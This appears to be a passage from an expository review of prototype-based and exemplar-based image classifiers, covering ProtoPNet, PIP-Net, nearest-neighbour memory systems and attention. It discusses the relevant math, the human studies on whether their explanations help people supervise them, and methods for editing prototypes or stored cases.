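Clicking to turn the stripes off changed the score by about the absolute value of the weight if the model was barely sure that a chest was striped, and by nearly twice that if it was very sure. The box was blue in both cases, so people couldn't tell how much the score would change.

People in the email and bird studies had only ten items and no feedback, so they also had little chance to learn when the model fails. The results describe people who are new to a system, and an experienced supervisor might do better.

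### Testing clarity on its own

Researchers could test whether clear concepts make corrections more useful by changing only the wording of the concepts. One group might see a box labelled "dark streaks on the chest", and another might see "boldly marked chest". The photographs, the model and its mistakes, the colours of the boxes and the effects of clicking them would stay the same.

The researchers would first need to test the wordings on other people. For every photograph, the majority answer should be the same under both wordings, so that the correct setting of each box is the same for both groups. People should agree almost unanimously about the clear wording but only about three quarters of the time about the vague one. Two more groups could read the same lists of features without seeing the model's output, to measure how much reading the lists alone improves people's bird identification.

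Half of the participants in each group could first practise identifying the two sparrows, with feedback, until they knew them well. The researchers would then record how many wrong concepts and how many right ones people changed, and how often they identified the bird correctly when the model was wrong. They could also ask people to predict the model's new answer before each click.

If vagueness is the problem, people given the vague wording should miss more of the model's mistakes and change more correct concepts, whether or not they have practised. If the wording makes little difference but people who have practised gain less from the concepts, familiarity would better explain the email results.

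## Prototype networks

Participants in the email study had to decide what "time pressure" meant before they could say whether an email contained it. A prototype network avoids this problem by showing pictures instead of names. But the volunteer on the bird survey still has to judge whether part of the new photograph looks like the part of a reference photograph shown beside it, and guess which similarity affected the network's classification.

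### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

Most prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. They wanted it to classify images the way people explain their own identifications, for example by pointing out that a bird's head looks like that of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. They trained it on the same 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used.

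An image-recognition network first divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches and turns each patch into a vector, which here is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a vector of the same length. For every prototype, the network measures the squared distance, d², to each patch and keeps only the closest patch. It then turns that distance into a score:

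score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. The table assumes ε = 0.0001.

| Squared distance | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.29 |

Only the score for an exact match depends much on ε. As distance increases, the score drops steeply at first and then levels off, like the similarity curve in the psychological models. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype from its own species and 1.447 against one from Brewer's sparrow. With the same ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

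The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Later training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the finished network relies mostly on evidence for a species rather than against it.

Training first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together. It rewards correct answers, and it also rewards the network when each training photograph has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and no patch close to the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype has a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights in the last layer.

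Replacing the prototypes could change some answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the right species scores far enough above the runner-up. With ten prototypes per species, that lead must be at least 13.9 points, so the proof covers only answers where the network favors the right species over the runner-up by odds of about a million to one or more. The finished networks identified between 76 and 80 percent of the birds correctly, at most 3.5 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same design. Adding the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8 percent.

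### Between a summary and a set of memories

ProtoPNet's prototypes are pieces of real photographs, so they are more like remembered examples than summaries. But the network keeps only ten of the roughly 1,470 patches available for each species (about 30 training photographs with 49 patches each), while an exemplar model would keep them all.

This puts the network between the two accounts of human categorization, near the models that store several summaries per category. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) gives an example of why several summaries can be better than one. Its model learned 500 prototypes from 60,000 images of handwritten digits without labels. The images of the digit 1 formed two groups in the model's feature space. The prototypes spread out within both groups, with none in the gap between them, where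 a single average might have fallen.

ProtoPNet combines its evidence more like a prototype model, though. Suppose a bird matches one prototype of species A very closely, at a squared distance of 0.01, but is far from the other nine, at 3 each. It is moderately close to all ten prototypes of species B, at 0.5 each. If every weight is 1, the similarity scores add up to 7.2 for A and 11.0 for B. The network then raises e to the power of each total and normalizes the results, which gives A a probability of about 2 percent.

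An exemplar model that treated the same references as ten remembered members of each species would reach the opposite answer. With a sensitivity of 5, the total similarity is 0.61 for A and 0.29 for B, so A has a 68 percent chance. The exemplar model adds up the similarities themselves, so one close match can determine the result. ProtoPNet adds up their logarithms, so moderate similarity to many references usually outweighs close similarity to one.

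### Which birds it should get wrong

Such a network should classify typical birds easily, because several of their parts will lie close to prototypes of the right species. A volunteer who expects it to do well on ordinary-looking birds will probably be right.

Exceptions should be much harder for these networks, and training seems likely to make this worse. Suppose one of the 30 photographs of a species shows a brown juvenile and the rest show black adults. The reward for closeness is an average over all the photographs, so the juvenile has little influence on it. The network can also earn the reward on that photograph with a single patch, such as a foot that looks like an adult's, without ever learning a prototype for brown plumage.

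Training also rewards prototypes for staying far from other species. This would discourage a prototype that suited the brown juvenile, because it would probably lie close to some other, brown species. Chen and colleagues also describe a way to automatically prune prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, because these prototypes usually show background. A prototype for an exception might be pruned for the same reason, since its nearest patches could also come from several species.

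If this is right, a ProtoPNet would misclassify the juvenile, much as Smith and Minda's students misclassified "wysezo" early in training. The students eventually learned the word, but the network can't learn the juvenile unless someone adds a prototype or retrains it. A good test of this prediction would compare accuracy on typical and atypical members of each species, with and without extra prototypes for the atypical ones. Overall accuracy can't test it, because a network can classify four in five birds correctly and still fail on nearly every exception.

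The network should also mislead people when its feature space differs from theirs, and researchers have tested this prediction in several ways.

### Matches that people can't see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, looked for cases in which a ProtoPNet's similarity scores would conflict with a person's judgment. They trained three versions of the network and chose bird photographs that it classified correctly. In one example, the network had matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They then changed the pixels, by amounts too small for people to notice, to move the match elsewhere. The network now matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, and still named the right species.

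Their other experiment was more realistic, since nobody would expect such carefully chosen noise in an ordinary bird survey. They saved the training photographs of 100 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. This could happen by accident if a survey collected its pictures from two sources. When they gave the network an uncompressed photograph of a bird from the compressed group, the photograph's similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although people could hardly see any difference between the compressed and uncompressed versions.

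The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression. Its explanation still showed two matching pieces of birds, and the volunteer would have no way to tell from the display that the file format had mattered. The network was relying on an irrelevant cue, as in the example of the snow behind the wolves, but this cue was not one a person could see.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on deliberately disturbed images made the network more robust but less accurate. They meant their results as a warning and did not dispute that prototypes are often useful.

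### What viewers made of the first networks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first human studies of ProtoPNet, part of a larger project with 950 participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. Participants were recruited online, and most knew little about machine learning. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. They also left out most of the technical detail, because ProtoPNet's full explanation of one answer contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights.

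In one task, people saw a single answer with its matches and said whether they thought it was correct. They believed 73.2 percent of the correct answers and 53.6 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose the network is right about 80 birds in 100 and the volunteer accepts its answers at the same rates. The volunteer would accept 59 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and reject 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones. About 85 percent of the accepted answers would be correct, only slightly better than the 80 percent from accepting every answer, and most of the rejected answers would have been right.

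In another task, which used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, people saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With GradCAM, a method that only highlights the regions of a photograph that influenced an ordinary network, people succeeded 71.2 percent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the displays differed, but it gives no sign that showing people pictures of similar parts helped more than showing them which regions influenced the network.

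Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched parts looked, and found no reliable relation between these ratings and ProtoPNet's scores. Their reported statistics correspond to only about ten data points per task, so they could have missed a moderate relation. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, a related network that checks the photograph for one prototype after another.

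People still liked having explanations. Across all the studies, they said they would give up explanations only if the model without them were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 points in high-risk ones. This preference is hard to justify by how much the explanations helped them.

### Newer ratings and a clinical trial

These participants judged early networks, so their ratings may not apply to later ones. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-based prototype networks and concluded that the gap between the networks' measures of similarity and people's judgements remains unresolved. A viewer can't tell from a match whether the network responded to colour, shape or texture.

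More recent ratings are only slightly better. *PiPS* (2026) adds prototypes to an already trained segmentation network, which labels what each part of an image shows. On average, 26 people rated the visual similarity of its matches 3.15 out of 5, just above the neutral 3. They gave 3.60 when asked whether they could find the prototype's feature in the new image. So people could often see the matched feature without finding the two images very similar.

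*ProtoSSL* (2026) reports a study in which seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from two electrocardiogram models. For cases that both models had classified correctly, the students rated whether each prototype was a good example of a diagnosis and whether its match was convincing. The better classifier didn't necessarily have the prototypes that the students preferred. This may be because training on diagnoses rewards any pattern that separates them, even if a doctor wouldn't consider it a clear example. Similarly, in bird images, a patch that distinguishes two sparrow species well may be typical of neither.

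The most informative study of professionals is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with a prototype network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the matching parts of earlier images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the estimate, and 14.3 with the matching parts added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it, since everyone went through the stages in the same order.

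The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. They had not trained to estimate age by eye, so it is more surprising that they didn't defer to the network more. The explanations made them slightly more confident but had no reliable effect on their trust in the network or on how often they relied on it when it was better than they were.

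Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Some did worse with explanations than without. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had mostly improved, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Some clinicians said the network's comparisons didn't fit the way they judged an image, which may be why the explanations put them off. A survey organizer who gives prototype explanations to all volunteers would probably see equally mixed results, and could find out who benefits by comparing each person's accuracy with and without the explanations.

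### Whether the parts do what the display shows

ProtoPNet computes its answer from the same scores it displays, which is a clear advantage over explanations added to a finished network. But the score attached to a wing may depend on more than the wing, because the image network can mix information from a wide area into the vector for each patch. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that contributions add up exactly to the answer in any network whose last layer is a weighted sum, so an exact sum doesn't by itself show that a part has the effect the display gives it.

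*Keeping Parts Honest* describes a part-based model built on a vision transformer, a newer design in which every image patch can draw on information from all the others. The model keeps the parts separate to prevent this mixing. To test the separation, the researchers replaced one part of an object with the same part of an object from another class. On the datasets of closely related classes, the evidence from the replaced part pointed to the replacement's class in 57 to 80 percent of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5 percent. The contributions of the other parts hardly changed. A volunteer could therefore assume that evidence attributed to the wing comes from the wing, and they need this to predict the effect of a hidden or damaged part.

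Researchers also check whether a prototype refers to the same thing in different photographs, usually with two scores. As *OPAL* (2026) explains, consistency measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same body part across test photographs of its species, and stability measures whether it still does so after small changes to the image. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), both scores come from work that also proposed a new architecture to improve them.

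| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| OPAL, birds | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| Strongest competitor in *Keeping Parts Honest* | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| Model in *Keeping Parts Honest* | 67.8 | 93.4 |

The scores run up to 100, and the two papers may not have used identical test conditions. Stability has become quite high, which answers part of Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism, but consistency is far enough below 100 that many prototypes could still match a head in one photograph and a wing in the next. Accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Removing two of OPAL's mechanisms left its accuracy unchanged but markedly reduced its consistency and stability.

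A prototype can also respond consistently to a feature that people wouldn't recognize. One that always matches the throat may be responding to its colour, its texture or the way light falls on it, and both scores would be equally high whichever it is.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that prototype pictures can constrain a network very little. They altered three bird classifiers so that the prototypes came from photographs of cars, and the two larger models lost little accuracy. Some of the matches looked reasonable, such as a black wing paired with a black car door. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to see a likeness between pictures placed side by side, so a plausible match is weak evidence about what the network uses.

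They also found that someone who can interfere with training may be able to make a prototype network for medical images give wrong answers while its explanations look normal. This requires much more access than a stranger would usually have. Even without an attacker, the car experiment shows that a network can have good accuracy and plausible pictures when its prototypes have nothing to do with birds. They expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to fool in these ways, because people can compare a named concept with the photograph.

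### Repairs and the failures they address

Researchers have proposed many improvements, each addressing a particular weakness. The table includes PIP-Net and ProtoViT. PIP-Net trains on two altered versions of each photograph, with an objective that favors assigning the same prototype to corresponding patches. Different species can share a prototype, and the network displays ten matching patches for each prototype. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer and lets one prototype consist of up to four small patches.

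| Repair | Failure it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Show several patches for each prototype | One picture doesn't reveal which property counts | The viewer has to work out what the patches share |
| Treat colour separately | The viewer can't tell colour from shape | Shape and texture are still mixed |
| Mark the relevant areas of training images | Prototypes match the background | The marking takes a lot of work |
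| Train on altered versions of each photograph, as in PIP-Net | Patches that look different to people are close in feature space | Some prototypes still mix body parts |
| Build prototypes from several small patches, as in ProtoViT | One rectangle covers more than the relevant part | The feature space may still differ from a person's |
| Train on disturbed images | Invisible noise moves the match | Accuracy drops |

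None of these repairs is aimed at exceptions. Giving each species more prototypes might help, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that a longer list is harder to understand and that nobody knows how to find the best number. Sharing prototypes between species shortens the list and might also help with exceptions, because an exception could be matched to a prototype it has in common with another species.

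Researchers have made considerable progress on mixed prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) compares networks by purity, the share of a prototype's displayed patches that show its most common body part. On the bird photographs, with the same kind of image network, purity was 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.13 for ProtoTree and 0.63 for PIP-Net. With a newer image network, PIP-Net's purity was 0.84, so a better image network can improve the explanations as well as the accuracy.

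### Letting people split a prototype

Michalski and colleagues also let people edit PIP-Net's prototypes. If a prototype responds to both heads and wings, a person sorts its displayed patches into two groups. The program copies the prototype, trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, and leaves the rest of the image network unchanged. It then retrains the weights that connect the two prototypes to the answers.

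They tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three sets of photographs. The program picked the ten prototypes in each set that seemed most mixed.

| Photographs | Judged mixed before | Judged more consistent after | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The task took six to ten minutes on average. In a separate test where the program chose the groups itself, purity on the birds rose from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. The participants' ratings are weaker evidence, because the participants had just done the sorting and no group rated prototypes that the program had split at random.

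The low agreement on cats and dogs is a problem when people share a system. Two volunteers would often have split the same prototype differently, and each would then have a network that suited them but might confuse the other. Michalski and colleagues suggest that agreement was low because these prototypes contained more than two concepts.

### What happens when someone removes a prototype

A volunteer may want to remove a prototype that shows a patch of sky. Setting its weight to zero is easy but can lower accuracy, while retraining the network may take hours or days. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method, which relies on many different sets of weights working about equally well.

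Their program keeps the image network and prototypes fixed and varies only the weights in the last layer. It finds the best weights, then estimates how much other weights would increase the network's error on the training data. The combinations of weights whose error stays within a chosen limit form the Rashomon set. When a person removes a prototype, the program searches the set for combinations in which that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it warns that removing the prototype would reduce accuracy too much.

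A simplified case with two prototypes shows why the other weights have to change. Suppose that both have a weight of 1, and that changing the weights by a and b increases the error by:

½ × h × (a² + 2rab + b²)

Here h is a constant, and r is close to 1 if the two prototypes usually match the same photographs, so that one can replace the other. Removing the first prototype sets a to −1, and the increase is then smallest when b equals r. If r is 0.9, the second prototype's weight should rise from 1 to 1.9, which keeps the increase to 0.095h. Leaving that weight at 1 would make the increase 0.5h, about five times as large. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case like this, in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, although the two were fairly different.

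To test the method with people, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. The network learned to use the squares. The researchers then asked 31 people to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. The researchers applied the same removals with three other methods.

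| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 |
| Retrain the last layer with a penalty on removed prototypes | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| Retrain the network with ProtoPDebug, an earlier editing method | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Choose from the Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, and some networks became much less accurate. Retraining only the last layer doesn't guarantee that a removed prototype stays out of use. The Rashomon method does, and it makes editing practical for people who know birds but not machine learning. But the squares were easy to spot. If a prototype is based on compression traces but looks like an ordinary wing, a person can't tell that it should be removed.

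Because the new weights apply to every later photograph, accuracy can stay stable overall while the model gets worse at recognizing some birds. In the two-prototype case, a typical bird that scores 4 on both prototypes has a total of 8 before the removal and 7.6 afterwards. A bird that scores 4 on the removed prototype but only 0.3 on the other, perhaps because a branch hides that part, drops from 4.3 to about 0.6 and may get the wrong name. The replacement works for birds that show both features, and these are likely to be the typical ones.

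The volunteer sees the removal as deleting one picture and has no reason to expect this. A program could show the effect by rerunning the model after each edit on a set of old photographs, chosen to include atypical birds, and listing those whose answers changed.

Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that classifies skin lesions. They picked ten of its 21 prototypes to remove because each either didn't focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The program removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. It warned against removing the tenth, which also seemed to focus on the wrong thing. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent.

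They present the warning as a protection against unreasonable edits, but it shows only that the network depends on the prototype, not that it should. If the prototype picks up something about how the photographs were taken, that shortcut will also help on test photographs from the same collection, and accuracy will drop even when a doctor is right to remove it. The prototype may instead respond to a real sign of disease that its picture doesn't make clear. A doctor would need photographs from another clinic to find out which.

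## Systems that decide by stored examples

Prototype networks keep only a few references per species, so an unusual bird may not resemble any of them. An exemplar-based system stores many more examples to compare it with. The volunteer on the bird survey would see a species name beside some earlier photographs, and could delete a photograph that had caused a wrong identification.

### Neighbours that vote

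In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) used stored training images to check an ordinary network's answers. A deep network transforms an image in successive layers, and at each layer their method finds the training images whose values at that layer are closest to those of the new image. If the network answers "panda" but many of these neighbours have other labels, the training data give the answer little support. On distorted images and images from unfamiliar categories, their measure of support was below 10 percent, while an ordinary network's confidence was 20 to 50 percent.

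In later systems, the nearest stored examples determine the answer. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Google DeepMind from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A fixed network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which the system stores with its label. For a new photograph, the system finds the closest stored lists, gives each a weight, adds up the weights for each label and picks the label with the highest total.

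One of the tested weights is e^(−distance), which is the exemplar model's similarity with a sensitivity of 1. Another common choice first divides the distance by 0.07, which gives a sensitivity of about 14. If two neighbours are at distances of 0.2 and 0.3, the closer one counts about 1.1 times as much as the other under the first weight and about 4.2 times as much under the second. With either weight, a label's share of the total weight has the same form as the exemplar model's chance of choosing a category.

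With both weights, accuracy fell when the system used more neighbours, because distant ones counted too much. Geirhos and colleagues therefore weighted neighbours by rank instead of distance, giving the closest a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3, the next 1/4 and so on. This method classified 83.6 percent of test photographs correctly, compared with 86.3 percent for a weighted-sum classifier trained on the same features. But the memory is easier to extend. When they stored labelled photographs from 64 new categories, the system recognized about 87 percent of new examples without training, and its accuracy on the old categories hardly changed. A bird survey could add a newly arrived species in the same way.

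These systems usually count only the closest cases and always give the label with the highest total, whereas the exemplar model in psychology predicts how often people will choose each label. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, point out that engineers fit their models to give correct labels, while psychologists fit theirs to reproduce people's answers, including the mistakes.

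### Deleting one case

Deleting a stored case can change how a system classifies an identical new one. Suppose a system's memory holds only Medin and Schaffer's nine cards, and each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2. Deleting the stored card 1110 lowers category A's total similarity to a new 1110 from 1.32 to 0.32, while B's total stays at 0.4096. The probability of answering A drops from 0.76 to 0.44, so B becomes the more likely answer.

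| New card | Chance of A before | Chance of A after |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1100 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1010 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1111 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1101 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Deleting the stored card changes the answer for only one of the 16 possible cards. Relabelling it as B instead lowers the chance for 1110 to 0.19 and still changes no other answer.

In a large memory, deleting a single example usually changes no answers. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) found in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* that fewer than 0.6 percent of the stored ImageNet photographs would change even one test answer if removed. The check is quick because the network needs no retraining, so a program could list the answers an edit would change before the volunteer confirms it.

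Deleting a photograph from the memory removes its influence completely only if the network that measures similarity was not also trained on it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoided this problem by training their network on abstract patterns generated by simple programs, so real photographs were only in the memory. But their best version identified only 27 percent of the birds in the 200-species collection, compared with 55 percent for a similar network trained on ImageNet.

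### Why small edits don't repair a general mistake

If the network places murky photographs close together regardless of which birds they show, deleting one misleading neighbour lets the next murky photograph take its place. Adding a correctly labelled case also helps little unless the photographs being classified closely resemble it. In the card example, an added case contributes 25 times as much to its category's total for an identical card as for a card with two mismatches.

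Sometimes the system makes an error even though its memory contains nothing to correct. In one of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' examples, the network treated the metal body, dial and hand of a weighing balance as separate things. The nearest stored photograph was correctly labelled and had similar-looking regions, but it showed a different kind of object. The fault lay in the measure of similarity, and changing that would affect every comparison the system makes.

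This limits what the volunteer can correct. Editing the memory can fix a mislabelled photograph or add a missing plumage, but if the system has learned to give the background more weight than the bird, someone has to retrain the network or change how much its features count.

### Exceptions and the missing summary

Exemplar models learned Smith and Minda's exception "wysezo" because they stored a copy of it. An exemplar-based system should likewise recognize a brown juvenile of a mostly black species if its memory contains a similar juvenile, though this also depends on the system's voting rule.

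If 20 neighbours vote equally, a single stored juvenile has 1/20 of the vote. The order-based weights of Geirhos and colleagues give it a weight of 1/2 if it is the closest, but the next two neighbours have a combined weight of 7/12 and can outvote it. If similarity falls with distance at a sensitivity of 14, a juvenile at a distance of 0.05 counts as much as about 35 photographs at 0.3. The system must therefore both store the exception and make similarity drop steeply enough for one close match to outweigh the other neighbours.

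Routine cleaning can remove exceptions too. Zubek and Kuncheva describe a 1972 method that deletes every stored case whose nearest neighbours would misclassify it. The method is meant to remove errors, but it would also delete wysezo, whose closest neighbours all belong to the other category. A 1968 method, which adds cases that the stored set so far misclassifies, would normally keep it. Zubek and Kuncheva liken the 1972 method to the prototype view of categories and the 1968 method to the exemplar view. A survey organizer who wants to keep unusual birds should therefore have a person check the cases that the 1972 method marks for deletion.

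The volunteer can trace a single mistake to particular stored photographs, which isn't always possible with a prototype network's ten references per species. But the system has no summary of what a crow looks like, so the volunteer has to build one from individual cases and may overlook exceptions.

The display may also leave out much of the evidence. Suppose a system adds up similarities over its whole memory, as the exemplar model does, and shows the five closest photographs. If those five are all crows, each with a similarity of 0.9, they add 4.5 to the total for crows. A thousand photographs of another species, each with a similarity of 0.01, add 10 to that species' total, so the system chooses it even though every photograph it shows is of a crow.

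### Whether neighbours help people supervise

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether neighbours help people predict a classifier's answers. They asked 149 people to predict whether it would label photographs as showing baseball. Some people also saw each photograph's four closest neighbours in a map of the network's features. In the last set of 20 photographs, this group predicted 14.3 of the classifier's answers correctly on average, compared with 12.8 for people who weren't shown neighbours.

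But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so someone who always assumed it was right would have scored 14. Seeing the neighbours also lowered people's own accuracy at judging the photographs from 99 percent to about 93 percent, while the other group's accuracy stayed at 98 percent. The researchers had chosen photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category, and the classifier did not decide by a vote of these neighbours. Even so, a volunteer who relies on such pictures may start to share the system's mistakes.

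Other studies asked people to accept or reject a classifier's answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), some people saw only the answer and the classifier's confidence, while others also saw three neighbours from the category it had chosen. The neighbours raised people's accuracy from 72.4 to 76.1 percent on everyday objects but lowered it from 61.7 to 57.2 percent on dog breeds. Accuracy probably fell on dog breeds because the wrong breed can look very much like the right one, so three similar pictures make a wrong answer convincing.

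*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) found a similar problem with a classifier that does decide by neighbours. The classifier chose a species by a vote among 20 stored photographs, then showed people up to five of the photographs of the winning species. People also saw the percentage of votes for that species, but not the photographs of other species that had counted in the vote. The table gives the results for birds, with about 60 people in each group.

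| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 41% | 90% |
| Confidence and neighbours | 33% | 96% |
| Confidence, neighbours and boxes around matching parts | 53% | 86% |

The groups worked with different classifiers and photographs, so the table does not isolate the effect of the display. A closer comparison used the same neighbours with and without the boxes. People were right 69.7 percent of the time with the boxes and 65.7 percent without, so marking the matching parts seems to help with birds. With everyday objects, the boxes made no reliable difference, and people who saw no neighbours did best.

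Showing people examples from other likely species helps them catch a classifier's errors. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared showing five neighbours from the chosen species with showing one neighbour from each of the five most likely species. With the second display, the share of the classifier's wrong answers that the 60 participants caught rose from 22 to 49 percent, while the share of right answers they accepted fell from 91 to 80 percent. Their overall accuracy rose from 55 to 65 percent, but the classifier had got half of the photographs in the pool wrong.

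Errors would be rarer on a real survey, since the classifier in that study was right on about 89 birds in 100. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, the wider display would help them catch about three more errors per 100 birds, but they would also reject about ten more correct answers. That may be worthwhile if an expert reviews the rejected photographs, but not if the survey discards them.

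### Examples chosen for people

In these studies, the network determined which photographs counted as similar. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a network on both category labels and people's similarity judgements. They collected 4,000 judgements by showing 80 people a reference picture of a butterfly or moth with two others and asking which of the two looked more like it. Training penalized the network for wrong labels and for placing the less similar picture too close to the reference.

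Other participants then had to say whether a new picture showed a butterfly or a moth. They saw the nearest example of each, but not the network's answer. In a second experiment, people without medical training had to sort chest X-rays into healthy lungs and pneumonia.

| Source of the two examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on labels | 60.5% | 63.8% |
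| Random choice | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Network also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The first network classified more than 97 percent of test pictures correctly in both tasks, but the butterfly and moth examples it chose helped people less than random examples did. Training on labels can put pictures of the same category close together even if they look quite different, so someone who picks the example that looks more similar may pick the wrong category.

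These results strongly support choosing neighbours in a space that matches human perception. But participants never judged whether the network was wrong, so the results concern labelling rather than oversight. Liu and colleagues also warn against choosing examples to persuade. When they paired the nearest example from the network's predicted category with the most distant example from the other category, accuracy on the butterflies and moths rose to 97.8 percent, but the same method would push people towards the network's answer when it was wrong.

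Neighbours also differ from the examples a teacher might choose. In *What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026), 24 adults picked pictures to teach someone about kinds of imaginary creatures that varied gradually between two extremes. When they could pick only one picture, the most popular choice was the middle of the range, at 26 percent, though some chose an extreme. With two pictures, the most popular choice was both extremes, and with three, the extremes and the middle.

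Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several mathematical rules. One rule adds up each creature's similarity to the most similar chosen picture, so a set scores high when it covers the whole category. This rule, alone or combined with a reward for variety, fitted people's choices better than rules that picked the most typical or the most varied creatures. The study did not test whether anyone learned better from the chosen pictures. Still, a set of photographs that covers the variation within each species might give the volunteer some of the summary that the system lacks, since one bird's neighbours show only a small part of that variation.

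### Labelled examples in a prompt

Language models can also use stored examples if someone puts them in the prompt. Geirhos and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a photograph together with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels. The model named 88.5 percent of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.6 percent without the neighbours.

Part of the mechanism resembles the exemplar model. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use a calculation called attention. The network gives the current item a query and each earlier item a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding the results gives their match, written q·k. Leaving out a scaling constant, the result is:

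output = (e^(q·k₁) × v₁ + e^(q·k₂) × v₂ + …) / (e^(q·k₁) + e^(q·k₂) + …)

If the earlier items are Medin and Schaffer's nine cards, and each value is 1 for category A and 0 for B, the output is A's share of the total similarity, as in the exemplar model. The numbers agree exactly if each feature is written as 1 or −1 and the match is multiplied by 0.805, because each weight is then 25 times the similarity in the earlier calculation, and the 25s cancel out. For the card 1110, the output is again 0.76.

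*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets attention as a kind of averaging over similar items, and compares examples in a prompt to temporary training data. With continuous features, attention matches Shepard's curve less exactly. The curve depends on the distance between items, but if all the vectors have the same geometric length, the attention weight depends on the square of that distance, as in the Gaussian kernel regression that *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) compares with attention.

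The larger differences come from the rest of the network. A value usually contains much more than a label, and the network learns queries and keys separately, so item A's measured similarity to item B may differ from B's to A. Later layers compare items that earlier layers have mixed together. A transformer also draws on what it learned in training, so the formula for one attention step doesn't show how the whole model categorizes.

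In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a puzzle to test whether transformers generalize by rule or by comparing examples. Suppose red squares and red circles belong to group 1, and blue circles belong to group 2. Someone who sorts by colour will put a blue square in group 2, but someone who compares it with the examples could choose either group, because it has the same shape as the red squares in group 1 and the same colour as the blue circles in group 2.

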